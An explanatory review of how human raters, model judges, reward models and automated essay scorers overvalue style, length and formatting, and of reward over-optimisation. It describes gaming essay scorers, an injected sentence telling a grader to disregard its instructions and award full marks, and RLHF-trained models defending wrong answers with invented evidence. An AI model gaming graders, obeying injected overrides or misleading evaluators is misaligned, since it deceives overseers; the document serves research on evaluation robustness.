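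A small comparison suggests that some model judges favor formatting much more than people do. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested five model judges on pairs in which one response used Markdown, the simple code that chatbots use for bold text, lists and headers. Two people, one of them the paper's first author, read 30 of the pairs and chose the Markdown version in 57 percent of their verdicts, which is too close to half to show a preference in a sample this small. Four of the model judges chose it 17 to 40 percentage points more often than the two people did, while GPT-4o's rate was close to theirs. The researchers left out the answers of a third volunteer, who chose "Response 1" with the same confidence for all 30 pairs.

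*Style over Substance?* (2026) rewrote research papers to read as if native or non-native English speakers had written them, then had models review them. The rewriting changed some decisions, but about equally often in each direction, so the decisions apparently weren't systematically biased toward native-sounding English.

### Formatting in reward models

If the preferred responses in a dataset have more bold text, a reward model trained on it won't necessarily learn to reward bold text, so finding out what the model has learned requires testing the model itself. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) illustrate the general point with two classifiers trained on the same data to judge whether one sentence contradicts or follows from another. They identified patterns that correlated with the labels, then edited them out of the text without changing the meaning. BERT's predictions depended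 on nine of ten such patterns, while those of RoBERTa, a related classifier, depended on only six.

*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) tested three reward models on RewardBench, a set of response pairs in which the better answer is known. It compared the models' accuracy on pairs where the better answer had more of a given feature with their accuracy where it had less.

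| Feature | GRM | FsfairX | INF |
|---|---|---|---|
| More paragraph breaks | 92.8% | 93.2% | 97.8% |
| Fewer paragraph breaks | 90.7% | 75.6% | 93.9% |
| More exclamation marks | 94.3% | 90.8% | 97.9% |
| Fewer exclamation marks | 85.6% | 71.1% | 90.7% |

All three models did worse when the better answer had fewer exclamation marks or paragraph breaks. FsfairX, with about 7 billion parameters, had the largest gaps, and INF, with 70 billion, had smaller ones. The results for bold text are too sparse to use. When the better answer had less bold text, accuracy was either 66.67 or 100 percent, so there may have been as few as three such pairs.

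These comparisons can't isolate the effect of a feature, because each row covers different pairs. For example, an answer that correctly refuses a dangerous request may have fewer exclamation marks than one that cheerfully complies, and such pairs could be harder for other reasons.

RM-Bench, another test that Shinoda and colleagues used, deals with this by presenting correct and incorrect answers in several styles. The more elaborate versions are longer and use more formatting.

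| Reward model | Accuracy when the correct answer is more elaborate | Accuracy when it is plainer |
|---|---|---|
| GRM | 86.7% | 45.7% |
| FsfairX | 88.4% | 49.8% |
| INF | 92.8% | 52.4% |

None of the three models did much better than chance (50%) when the wrong answer had the more elaborate style. This is strong evidence that style affects rewards, but RM-Bench combines formatting with length, so its results can't show how much each contributes.

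Some of the mistakes may involve very small differences in score. In one example, FsfairX gave −3.0468 to a short, correct explanation of why leaves change colour and −3.0312 to a longer, heavily formatted one that invented an "autumn hormone". Under the Bradley–Terry formula, that gap of 0.0156 gives the false answer a 50.4 percent chance of winning, which is almost even. But a developer who used the reward model to label pairs for training would still record the false answer as the preferred one.

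Shinoda and colleagues tried to reduce the bias by finding the artificial neurons whose activity correlated most with each surface feature and fixing them at their median values. This made little difference to FsfairX. Its accuracy rose from 71.1 to 72.2 percent when the better answer had fewer exclamation marks, apparently because it judged one more pair correctly, and fell slightly when the better answer had fewer paragraph breaks. For comparison, they applied an existing correction based on length. With this correction, GRM was nearly as accurate on RM-Bench when the correct answer was plain (67.0 percent) as when it was elaborate (69.5 percent). The correction reversed the bias in FsfairX, which scored 59.6 percent when the correct answer was elaborate and 80.1 percent when it was plain.

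### Pairs where people chose the plainer answer

*BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, September 2026) tested five reward models on 1,000 pairs of responses from Chatbot Arena. In each pair, one response was at least 1.3 times as long as the other and had at least as much formatting, but the human voter chose the shorter one. The models agreed with the voters on 20.3 to 50.7 percent of the pairs, with an average of 32.8 percent.

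The selection of pairs accounts for some of this apparent bias. Suppose that for every pair in the original data, 60 percent of people would prefer the longer response. A reward model that predicted the majority's choice perfectly would always choose the longer response. It would agree with 60 percent of all votes but with none in this test, which includes only pairs in which the voter preferred the shorter response. To measure bias, we would also need the reward models' accuracy on similar pairs in which the voter preferred the longer response. We could then compare how often the models and the voters chose the longer response overall.

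Liu and colleagues use the test to evaluate a correction similar to probe nulling, but it adjusts the weights of the reward head and covers seven attributes, including length, formatting and confidence. The method selects which attributes to correct for each new dataset based on how strongly they are related to the rewards, without using the human preferences.

Combining several corrections raised average agreement on the Arena pairs from 32.8 to 50.8 percent, and accuracy on the RM-Bench pairs with a plainer correct answer from 52.5 to 60.8 percent. In both tests the plainer response is always the right choice, so a correction that went too far would also score well. The researchers limited this risk by rejecting adjustments that lowered accuracy too much on ordinary preference data. A stronger check would be to report accuracy on RM-Bench pairs with an elaborate correct answer, where the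 length correction for FsfairX failed.

There is much less evidence about whether reward models favour a confident tone. Shinoda and colleagues did not test it. Liu and colleagues used a benchmark with a section on assertiveness, but they averaged its results with those for six other biases, including length and flattery. A developer could easily test for the preference directly by applying Park and colleagues' word swaps to correct and incorrect answers and checking whether the rewards change.

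### Why raters might fall back on style

One explanation for many of these findings is that raters judge by style when substance is too costly to check. The argument has four premises:

1. Noticing style takes less effort than checking substance.
2. Raters often don't have the time or incentive to check.
3. When they haven't checked, they treat good style as a sign of good substance.
4. In the responses they compare, style is a poor guide to substance.

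If all four hold, raters will overvalue style, and they will do so most where facts are hardest to check.

The claim about effort has good support. Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers agreed with one another much less about factual errors than about whether a model had refused to answer (0.64 against 0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement). The evaluators of healthcare chatbots also said accuracy was harder to judge than clarity.

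Lack of time is another plausible explanation, at least for crowdwork. Hosking and colleagues told raters to check facts on Google or Wikipedia and paid them £0.60 for each pair of responses. Median pay across their experiments was more than £13 an hour, which implies that a typical rater spent less than three minutes looking for seven kinds of error in two responses. Specialist raters who spend longer on each pair may behave differently.

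Treating style as a sign of substance can be sensible. Suppose a response's quality θ has an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The rater sees its style, s, which equals θ plus random noise with a variance of 4, and the result of a check, c, which equals θ plus independent noise with a variance of v. If everything is normally distributed, the best estimate of quality is

(s/4 + c/v) / (1 + 1/4 + 1/v)

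A perfectly rational rater would give style a weight of 0.05 after a careful check (v = 0.25), 0.17 after a hurried one (v = 4), and 0.20 with no check. The rater would therefore rely on style about three and a half times as much after a hurried check as after a careful one. The rater's estimate becomes inaccurate when someone can improve s without improving θ.

The premise that style is a poor guide is therefore the one most likely to vary from case to case. A student who spells well may also tend to reason well, so a teacher can learn something from spelling. Language models write correct sentences whether or not their facts are right, so correct language is now very weak evidence of accuracy. Other features may still be informative. Hosking and colleagues found fewer factual errors in complex responses than in simple ones (18.6 against 25.0 percent), but with only about 60 responses of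 each kind, the difference could be due to chance.

Two results fit the overall argument. In Park and colleagues' experiment, the confident tone had its largest effect on missing steps, the hardest kind of error to notice. In the puzzle experiment, people who could see the board still thought the messages sounded confident, but they rated wrong placements lower anyway. Neither study took one kind of error and varied both the tone and the difficulty of checking, so neither fully tests the argument.

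The main rival explanation is that raters simply like confident, well-formatted answers and would choose them even if checking took no effort. An experiment could separate the two explanations by giving raters pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer, with the incorrect one randomly written in either a plain style or a confident, well-formatted one. Half the raters would also get a reliable answer key. If style makes raters choose the wrong answer just as often with the key as without it, the argument is wrong, at least for that task. If style matters only without the key, the argument still stands. Detecting a fall in wrong choices from 60 to 50 percent would take nearly 400 judgments in each group.

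The experiment should also include pairs in which both answers are correct. If raters with the key still prefer the formatted answer, they probably like the formatting for its own sake, and giving them more time to check facts wouldn't change that. The developer then has to decide whether that preference is part of helpfulness.

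## How automated essay scorers were gamed

Ellis Page, who developed the first automated essay scorer in the 1960s, accepted that a computer could not judge good writing directly. In 1966 Page coined "trin" for an intrinsic quality that a teacher cares about, such as good diction, and "prox" for something measurable that tends to go with it. Computers then could not tell whether a word was apt, but they could calculate the share of an essay's words missing from a list of common ones, and students with better diction probably use more uncommon words. Perelman (2020), in *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater*, recounts this history but prefers the terms "construct" and "proxy".

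Proxies are weak measures because people can produce them without the quality they stand for. Perelman compares them to a house full of bookshelves. The owner is probably well-read, but anyone can buy books by the foot. If a program counts uncommon words, a student can raise the score by memorising a list of them.

### How e-rater turned writing into numbers

ETS has used a scoring engine called e-rater since 1999. *Automated Essay Scoring With e-rater® V.2* (Attali and Burstein, 2006) describes the second version, which replaced the first version's more than 60 features with ten.

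| Feature | What the program calculated |
|---|---|
| Grammar, usage, mechanics, style (four features) | Errors or stylistic faults per word |
| Organisation | How many of the expected parts of an essay were present |
| Development | Average length of the parts |
| Vocabulary | How rare the words were |
| Word length | Average number of characters per word |
| Topic vocabulary (two features) | Which score level's essays used the most similar words, and how similar the words were to those in top-scoring essays |

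The engine combined these into a score with a weighted sum:

score = a + b · (w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₀z₁₀)

Each z is the essay's value on one feature, measured in standard deviations above or below the average, and each w is that feature's weight. The constants a and b give the engine's scores the same average and spread as one human rater's. Developers can find the weights with a regression that predicts human scores from the features, or set them by judgment. Organisation and development generally received the largest weights, while the two topic features together received only 15 percent on average.

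To measure organisation, e-rater labelled each stretch of text as an introduction, thesis, main point, supporting idea or conclusion, using software trained on human-labelled essays. It then compared the result with a minimal five-paragraph essay, which has an introduction, three main points with a supporting idea for each, and a conclusion. A missing part lowered the score, and a fourth main point did not raise it. E-rater measured development as the average length of the parts. A student could therefore do well on both features by writing long passages that looked like supporting ideas but did not support the main points.

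Attali and Burstein tried to make each feature relatively independent of essay length. But the two most heavily weighted features were the number of parts and their average length, which multiply to roughly the length of the essay. Eight parts make 240 words if they average 30 words each and 480 if they average 60, so the two features together contained a good deal of information about length.

The error rates also favoured long essays slightly. The program added 1 to each error count before dividing by the number of words, so an essay with no grammar errors had a rate of 1/200 if it was 200 words long and 1/400 if it was 400 words long. Repeating the whole essay could also lower its error rate. An essay with three errors in 200 words has a rate of 4/200, or 0.0200. The doubled essay has six errors in 400 words and a rate of 7/400, or 0.0175.

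None of the ten features depended on whether the essay's claims were true or its argument made sense. E-rater found grammar errors by searching for neighbouring words that rarely occur together in edited text, so scrambling an essay's words would probably have lowered its score, but grammatical nonsense could avoid that penalty.

### Experts try to mislead the engine

ETS had already invited specialists in writing, linguistics, language testing and software to attack the first version of e-rater. For *Stumping E-Rater* (Powers, Burstein and colleagues, 2001), it asked them to write essays that e-rater would score higher or lower than they deserved. Two human readers scored within a point of each other on 92 percent of the essays, while e-rater and a human reader did so on 65 percent, according to the summary in *Machine Scoring Fails the Test*, a 2013 position statement from the National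 Council of Teachers of English.

Agreement within a point is normally easy to achieve, so 65 percent is very poor. But the specialists wrote these essays to make e-rater score them wrongly, so the figure doesn't show how it performed on ordinary essays.

The writers found it easier to get scores that were too high than too low. Some essays that repeated whole paragraphs got the top score of 6 from e-rater and very low scores from human raters. So did some that used key phrases from the question but simply agreed with the argument they were supposed to analyse. E-rater underrated some essays with subtle transitions between ideas or frequent literary allusions.

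Powers and colleagues warned that e-rater could fail if it were the only scorer in an important test. *Stumping e-rater* (Powers, Burstein and colleagues, 2014) reports that ETS changed later versions of the software to flag essays with this kind of repetition and send them straight to human raters.

### Meaningless essays with top scores

According to Perelman's *BABEL Generator*, defenders of automated scoring replied to such demonstrations that expert writers could fool the engines but students could not. In 2014 Perelman and three undergraduates, Louis Sobel, Damien Jiang and Milo Beckman, therefore tried to fool the engines with something less intelligent than any student. Over four weekly meetings they wrote BABEL, a program that turns up to three keywords into an essay of grammatical nonsense. They based its design largely on the published description of e-rater's features. One essay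 that received a 6 contains the sentence "Gravity catalyzes brains to transmit pendulums to remuneration."

BABEL's essays received high scores from all four engines that the group could get access to. For e-rater, Perelman paid to use an ETS practice website for the GRE and obtained scores for 38 essays. Sixteen received a 6, and 14 of those were between 950 and 999 words long. The full list of scores shows how closely they followed length:

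| Length in words | Essays | Scored 4 | Scored 5 | Scored 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 481 to 558 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 621 to 946 | 12 | 0 | 10 | 2 |
| 955 to 998 | 21 | 0 | 7 | 14 |

The average score rises from 4.2 in the shortest group to 5.7 in the longest. Better content can't explain the rise, because these essays were all equally meaningless. With student essays, the same pattern could mean that better writers write more. Length may not fully explain the rise, because Perelman made the longest essays by interleaving paragraphs from two shorter ones, which would also have changed their structure. Another essay, at 1,071 words, exceeded the limit and received a warning and a zero.

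The practice site scored essays with e-rater alone, so the experiment shows which writing e-rater gave high scores to but not whether the same writing would have scored well in the examination.

### The test-maker's defences

A BABEL essay would fail in the real GRE because a person also reads every essay. The rule that Perelman quotes from ETS's website in 2020 made the final score the average of the human score and e-rater's if the two closely agreed. If they didn't, a second person read the essay and only the human scores counted. (In the system that ETS described in 2014, e-rater's score served only as a check.)

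Averaging the human and e-rater scores protects a test better against nonsense essays than against modest score inflation. Suppose padding and long words raise e-rater's score by half a point but don't affect the human reader's score. If the two scores are still close enough that no second person reads the essay, the final score rises by a quarter of a point.

ETS also programmed e-rater to attach warning flags, called advisories, to essays with excessive repetition, text copied from the question, off-topic answers, unusual length or structures the program cannot analyse. In important tests, a flagged essay usually goes to a person. *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays* (Cahill, Chodorow and Flor, 2018) describes these flags and reviews a 2014 study of the trick of memorising impressive words. Bejar, Flor and colleagues replaced up to 5 percent of the words in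 GRE essays with longer, rarer synonyms, and 80 to 90 percent of the essays kept the same e-rater score.

That is good evidence that adding a few long words does little to raise a score. Perelman points out that 5 percent of a 200-word essay is only ten words. A student who also wrote more, or used many more long words, might gain more.

Cahill and colleagues then built a flag to detect BABEL essays. They generated 106,239 BABEL essays for 100 questions from five writing tasks. The 2014 version of e-rater gave most of them a 4 or a 5 and flagged none. The 2016 version, which had new features for coherence and grammar, gave lower scores on some tasks, but the researchers still considered the scores much too high.

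Cahill and colleagues' detector is a classifier that sorts essays into two groups using only e-rater's own feature values. It separated 21,851 BABEL essays from 19,409 genuine ones without a mistake. They also ran it on 434,656 essays from real tests, and it flagged 90. (The figure of 76 in their abstract covers only one of the five tasks.) Human raters had given all but one of the 90 a score of 1 or less, or had judged them impossible to score. False alarms would therefore be very rare.

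The classifier's success helps explain why e-rater had failed. On the vocabulary feature, the values for BABEL essays did not overlap with those for genuine essays. A classifier can flag such values as abnormal, but in a weighted sum like e-rater's, rarer words earn more points even if no real student writes that way.

Cahill and colleagues acknowledge that an essay with some nonsense mixed into reasonable text would be harder to catch. They tried a more general test that measures how closely an essay's words are related. On four of the tasks, the most cohesive BABEL essays were only as cohesive as the least cohesive genuine ones. On the fifth, where students compare two sources, the two groups' scores overlapped considerably.

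### What coached students could gain

Perelman replied that the detector solved a problem that didn't exist, because no student could run BABEL in an exam room. Students could still memorise rare words and pad their sentences, and test-preparation companies knew enough about e-rater to teach them how. He doubted that the detector would catch such essays.

Coaching of this kind is older than automated scoring. Perelman cites a 1983 account of a placement test at Brooklyn College, where readers found a batch of papers that used "however", "accordingly" and "therefore" in the same order, paragraph after paragraph. The readers noticed the pattern because they had read several such papers, so an engine that scores each essay separately would need an additional check to find it.

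The best-known sign that coaching might have affected e-rater's scores comes from a 2012 ETS study by Bridgeman, Trapani and Attali. On average, e-rater scored GRE issue essays by test-takers from mainland China more than half a point higher than human raters did. The standardised difference was 0.60, which is large for two scores meant to measure the same thing. The researchers suggested that one possible cause was coaching schools that have students memorise long passages. A human rater who noticed that such a passage was slightly off topic might mark it down, while e-rater would reward its grammar and structure.

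Another plausible cause involves no gaming. Mandarin has no articles, and Perelman cites research in which Criterion, the classroom version of e-rater, correctly identified only about 40 percent of article errors and 25 percent of preposition errors. Barkaoui and Woodworth also cite a 2018 study that found e-rater less severe than human raters on language errors and more generous about organisation and development. Well-organised essays with many small grammatical mistakes would therefore score higher with e-rater than with people, even if the students had memorised nothing.

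Comparing Mandarin speakers from mainland China with those from elsewhere would help separate these explanations, since article errors should affect both groups, while the coaching schools should mainly affect the mainland group. The half-point gap shows that e-rater and the human raters rewarded different things, but it does not by itself show how many students were gaming the engine.

### Why agreement did not reveal the problem

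E-rater passed the usual test, which is agreement with human raters. In nine of the ten groups of essays Attali and Burstein examined, its scores agreed with a second human rater's at least as well as the first human rater's did.

Agreement with human raters on ordinary essays can't show how an engine will score unusual ones. When students write in good faith, those who develop their ideas also tend to write longer paragraphs, so an engine can match human scores by measuring paragraph length. Length stops indicating development only when students pad their paragraphs, and few essays in a normal sample are padded. Suppose an engine matches the human score on 70 percent of good-faith essays and on no gamed ones. If 1 essay in 100 is gamed, overall agreement falls only to 69.3 percent.

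Attali and Burstein also noted that scoring by length alone could agree with human raters almost as well as the raters agreed with each other, and that such a system would clearly not be valid. Length alone doesn't always do that well. In *How Far Can Sub-3B Open Language Models Go in Zero-Shot Essay Scoring* (2026), a crude formula that gives the shortest essay in a batch the lowest score and the longest the highest reached a QWK of 0.523 on a widely used set of essays. That is well below the usual minimum of 0.70, but it is still a lot of agreement for a formula that uses only length.

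### The 2012 competition

Those essays came from the Automated Student Assessment Prize (ASAP), a competition the Hewlett Foundation sponsored in 2012. Nine vendors' engines scored essays from American state tests, and Mark Shermis and Ben Hamner reported that the engines' scores were similar to human raters' scores. A University of Akron press release called the levels of accuracy "virtually identical".

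Perelman (2024), in *Critique of Mark D. Shermis and Ben Hamner*, objects that the study measured human raters and engines against different standards. It compared the two human raters with each other, but compared each engine with a "resolved" score calculated from the two human scores. In four of the eight essay sets, which contained 55 percent of the essays, the resolved score was the higher of the two human scores.

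Suppose two human raters are each equally likely to give a borderline essay a 3 or a 4, and the resolved score is the higher of the two. The raters will agree half the time. An engine that always gives such essays a 4 will match the resolved score 75 percent of the time, but it will match each rater individually only half the time. Developers could train engines on resolved scores, so the engines could learn to round up.

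Three other essay sets used the sum of the two human scores. This is a fairer target, but it too favours the engines, because random errors partly cancel when scores are added. If any two human raters correlate at r, a third rater of the same quality should correlate with the sum of their scores at

r · √(2 / (1 + r))

This gives a way to check how well the engines did on those three sets:

| Essay set | Correlation between two human raters | Expected for a third human against the sum | Median engine against the sum |
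|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| 7 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| 8 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.70 |

The engines appear to beat people by 0.06 to 0.09 when the last column is compared with the first. The median engine is about as good as another human rater when the middle column is used instead. That result still favours the engines and weakens Perelman's suggestion that human scorers performed more reliably overall.

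Essay set 2 provided the cleanest comparison because it was the only set where the second rater and the engines had the same target: the resolved score was simply the first rater's score. For ideas, organisation and style, the second rater matched that score on 76 percent of essays and the best engine on 70 percent. For grammar and spelling, the figures were 73 and 69 percent. Human raters thus did better than the engines on this set and about as well on three others. The four sets with the higher-score rule can't show whether people or engines scored more accurately.

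Perelman also complains that half the sets tested whether students had understood a reading passage, with scoring criteria that did not cover writing ability. He adds that the organisers removed all the paragraph breaks, so an essay's structure and an engine's ability to judge it could count for little. Shermis later told a reporter that major vendors had set a condition that the study include no statistical tests.

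The dispute was about how well engines imitate human raters on ordinary essays. Even a perfect result would have been little evidence about whether the engines could be gamed, because human raters had already scored these essays for the states and the students had no reason to write for a machine.

ASAP's essays later became a standard test for new engines, and researchers also used them to study gaming. In *Calling Out Bluff*, Singla, Bhatia and colleagues (2020) altered the essays and had five engines score them again. One engine used hand-made features and four used neural networks. The researchers inserted song lyrics, speeches, false statements or unrelated Wikipedia sentences, making some essays up to 25 percent longer, and in other tests they shuffled sentences or introduced bad grammar. On a 10-point scale, people lowered their scores for the altered essays by about 3 to 4 points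 on average. The engines lowered theirs by no more than 2 points, and on some tests raised them by up to 1. Singla and colleagues recommend reporting results from such tests alongside QWK, which can't detect this kind of failure.

### Engines built on language models

Newer engines use language models, which represent words in context instead of counting a few features. How developers build these engines affects how students can game them.

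One way to build an automated scorer is to fine-tune a language model, which means training it further on essays with human scores. Ravindran and Choi (2025), working at ETS, fine-tuned DeBERTa, a fairly small model, on 15,528 student essays for *Investigating Adversarial Robustness in LLM based Automated Essay Scoring*. On 10,356 other essays, the model reached a QWK of 0.87 with human scores, higher than the 0.83 between ACT's two human raters. They then altered the essays and measured the average change in score on the 6-point scale.

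| Alteration | Average change in score |
|---|---|
| Essay followed by one copy of itself | +0.93 |
| Essay followed by two copies of itself | +1.28 |
| Three sentences of sophisticated nonsense added | −0.05 |
| Ten words typical of high-scoring essays added | −0.09 |
| Paragraphs put in random order | −0.06 |
| Words put in random order | −2.10 |

Fancy vocabulary no longer helped, but copying text just once raised the scores of nearly 80 percent of essays by at least a point. Essays that people had scored 4 gained the most, an average of 1.04 points, which could be enough to change a student's result. Shuffling the paragraphs made almost no difference, which suggests that the engine's scores depended little on the order of an argument.

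The likely reason is that longer essays in the training data had higher human scores, while few if any essays repeated their own text in full. The engine could therefore learn to reward length but had little or no data from which to learn to penalize repetition. Ravindran and Choi note that a simple program can detect exact copies, but students could also repeat themselves in different words, which this study did not test.

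Another approach uses a large language model to identify specific features of a response and a regression to combine them into a score. In *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, Walsh and Ivan (2026) tested an engine of this kind that used GPT-5 models. It scores short answers about how to handle difficult situations at work or college, and writing quality is not supposed to affect the scores. They altered 545 answers, whose original scores averaged 3.11 on a scale from 1 to 5.

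Copying an answer lowered the average score to 2.82. Adding a summary of the scenario made answers 77 percent longer but left the average almost unchanged, at 3.12. Adding a stock sentence that promised a respectful and non-judgmental approach raised the average to 3.28. It also narrowed the spread of scores, which suggests that weak answers gained the most.

Off-topic answers lost much more. When Walsh and Ivan paired answers with a question about a different skill, the average score fell to 1.69, but it fell only to 2.38 when the new question was about the same skill. A memorised answer about teamwork might therefore still earn some credit on a teamwork question it doesn't fit.

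These results are much better than DeBERTa's, but the two studies differ in more than the type of engine. The answers in Walsh and Ivan's study averaged only 54 words, and their engine measured interpersonal skills rather than writing. Both researchers work for the company that runs the test. Their study shows that an engine can resist padding, but not that every engine built on a large model will.

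A third approach avoids training on scored essays. The developer gives a language model the scoring instructions and asks it for a score. Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026), in *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, tried this with five open models on 24,728 American student essays. The best reached a QWK of 0.60, and all five scored more harshly than people on average. Models that have not learned from human scores may also avoid the raters' association between length and quality. *How Far Can Sub-3B Open Language Models Go in Zero-Shot Essay Scoring* tested small models this way in 12 configurations, and in 11 of them the models underrated longer essays more. Language models that compare chatbot responses tend to overrate longer ones.

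Such engines agree less with human raters than the fine-tuned DeBERTa did, although newer and larger models may do better. Training these engines on human scores to improve their agreement could teach them to reward length too.

Scoring engines that follow written instructions have a weakness that e-rater did not, because students can put instructions of their own in an essay. *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026) reports a small test of this on 100 ninth-grade essays from Estonia. The researchers added one sentence to each essay, telling the grader to disregard its earlier instructions and award full marks. GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, then gave the essays an average of 6.43 more points on a 27-point scale. Every essay gained at least 2 points, and one gained 16. E-rater would have treated the added sentence as just a few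 more words to count. A human reader would notice it immediately, so the trick is most dangerous where nobody reads the essay.

### Engines in state tests

Texas and ACT already use software alone to score some responses. Australia planned to have software score all the writing in its national school tests by 2020, but postponed the plan indefinitely after criticism from Perelman and others.

*Long Context Automated Essay Scoring with Language Models* (2025) states that large-scale assessments already use large language models to score essays. The term there includes older models such as BERT, from 2018, which can process only 512 tokens at a time. An engine that cuts essays off at that point can neither reward padding nor penalise nonsense beyond it. To judge how a state's engine could be gamed, one would need to know which kind of model it uses, whether its developers trained it on human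 scores, and how it handles long essays.

Outsiders can seldom test whether a scoring engine can be gamed. Pearson, which makes a rival engine, refused Perelman access in 2012. Perelman says ETS later offered access only if it could review any resulting publications and remove references to its products. The tests of newer engines described above covered research models, a trial on Estonian essays and a company's own product, but none examined an engine that scores an American state test. A state could run the same checks by copying, padding and shuffling a few hundred real essays, then publish how much the scores change.

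## What happens when a language model is trained against a learned reward

Research on essay scoring suggests how training a policy against a reward model could go wrong. Raters give some weight to surface features such as length and polish, and a reward model trained on their judgments learns to do the same. Training against that model shifts the policy towards text with more of these features, eventually to the point where they no longer indicate quality and the reward rises whether or not the responses improve.

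One objection to the first step is that longer essays often say more, so raters may be right to score them higher. Nobody knows how much of the link between length and scores is bias. But trainee teachers gave arguments lower scores because of spelling mistakes, and readers reported fewer errors in confidently worded explanations, so some of the weight that raters give to presentation is unearned, even if the unearned part is small for any one feature.

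A reward model also doesn't necessarily reproduce its raters' biases. Developers can select or correct the training data, and some newer reward models penalise length in correct mathematics answers. This makes it risky to predict that responses will get longer, but a policy can exploit a bias in either direction. If a reward model overrates brevity, for example, the policy can raise its reward by leaving out things that readers need.

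### How a small weight becomes a large change

The third step, in which training moves the text, follows from the training objective. The policy that maximises the reward minus the penalty β for moving away from the original policy is

π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

where π₀ is the original policy and Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, note that the objective equals β · log Z(x) minus β times the KL divergence of the policy from π*. KL divergence measures how far one policy is from another, as the average logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities they give to a response. It is zero when the two policies are identical and positive otherwise, so no policy can do better than π*.

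Suppose the original policy gives a short response with probability 0.9 and a long one with probability 0.1, and their rewards are 0 and 1. The optimal policy gives the long response 23 percent of the time when β is 1, and more than 99.9 percent of the time when β is 0.1.

Suppose a policy's response lengths are normally distributed with a mean of 200 words and a standard deviation of 80, and length is independent of quality. The reward model adds 0.005 for each word, so a response that is 80 words longer than an equally good one wins about 60 percent of the time. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, show that in a case like this training moves the average by the variance of the feature times its reward per unit, divided by β. Here that is 80² × 0.005 / β, or 32/β words.

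| | Original policy | β = 1 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in words | 200 | 232 | 520 |
| Reward gained from length | 0 | 0.16 | 1.6 |
| KL divergence from the original | 0 | 0.08 | 8 |
| Quality gained from length | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With β at 0.1, the average response is longer than all but about 1 in 30,000 of the original responses. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a reward gain of 1.6 implies that raters would prefer the longer response 83 percent of the time, although it is no better. In practice, training may stop well before reaching this optimum.

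A useful reward model also responds to quality, so training against it should improve the responses. If the parts of the reward that come from length and quality are independent and normally distributed, each accounts for a share of the gain in reward equal to its share of the variance. In this example, length contributes a standard deviation of 0.4 to the reward. If quality contributes 0.5, then 39 percent of the gain comes from length and only 61 percent from improved quality.

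Longer responses may also be better. If length and quality correlate at 0.3 in the original policy's responses, a reward for length alone raises average quality by 0.12 standard deviations when β is 1, and by 1.2 when β is 0.1. The second figure assumes that the correlation still holds at around 520 words, a length the original policy almost never reached. That is doubtful, because a writer can always add words without having more to say.

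### Over-optimisation

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens as optimisation continues. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of raters and treated its scores as the truth. They labelled 100,000 pairs of responses with the gold model and trained smaller reward models on most of the pairs. They then optimised responses against the smaller models and tracked the scores from both the smaller models and the gold model.

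The smaller model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and then fell. Gao and colleagues call the decline overoptimisation. They studied it in reinforcement learning and in a simpler method called best-of-n, in which the policy writes n responses and the reward model picks one. For best-of-n, the gold score followed

gain = d · (a − b · d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original policy, and a and b depend on the reward model. If a is 1 and b is 0.2, for example, the gain peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5, which corresponds to picking the best of about 1,400 responses. Picking from more responses then makes the result worse. The researchers fitted this formula using up to 1,000 responses per prompt, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

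Independent, normally distributed errors in the reward model can't explain the fall in quality. Optimising against such a reward partly selects responses that scored too high by chance, but quality still rises. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to responses unlike those in the training data. In one of their examples, a reward model learns from ordinary answers that longer is better, then keeps rewarding length after it stops improving the answer. Larger reward models and more training data reduced the problem.

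The labels in this experiment were always correct, because the gold model defined what correct meant. The decline therefore came entirely from the gap between the smaller reward model and the gold model that labelled its data. Human raters add a second gap, between what they prefer and what is good, which Gao and colleagues acknowledge their experiment leaves out.

### Limits, fresh labels and checkable answers

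Developers can limit the damage by keeping the policy close to its starting point. When Gao and colleagues varied the penalty β in reinforcement learning, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved. The penalty worked like stopping training early and did not improve responses at a given distance. The researchers warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

A developer then has to decide how far is far enough. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, relate the answer to the amount of preference data. They find that the achievable gain grows roughly as

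√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. Once K exceeds roughly log M, moving further brings no more improvement and risks over-optimisation. The returns from more data diminish quickly. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M, which raises the achievable gain by only about 41 percent. The formula fitted their experiments closely, but they too used a large reward model in place of raters, so the formula doesn't account for human bias.

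*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports a similar pattern of over-optimisation in methods that skip the separate reward model and fit the policy directly to preference pairs. Adding a length correction did not reduce the over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

Collecting new labels during training is a stronger remedy. If the policy begins to write 520-word responses, the developer can have raters judge some of them and retrain the reward model on those judgments. Gao and colleagues estimate from their formulas that splitting reinforcement learning into k rounds, with new labels for each, would raise the final gold score by an amount proportional to log k, but they did not test this.

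New labels can bring the reward model closer to the raters' judgments, but they don't correct the raters' own errors. If raters overrate confident answers, they will do the same when they produce the new labels. Lamparth and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Wen and colleagues in which models trained on human feedback learned to defend wrong answers with more convincing evidence, some of it invented or selectively chosen. Evaluators with limited time approved the answers more often, although correctness barely changed. This result, which came from real people, is what we would expect from the argument about essay scoring.

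Tasks with checkable answers are the clearest exception. A developer can reward a mathematics answer for being correct or a program for passing its tests, so raters' tastes don't affect the reward. But this protects only the qualities the test checks. In Wen and colleagues' study, trained models also wrote code that passed the evaluators' tests but was harder to read. Much of what people ask chatbots, such as how to handle a disagreement with a friend, has no answer key.

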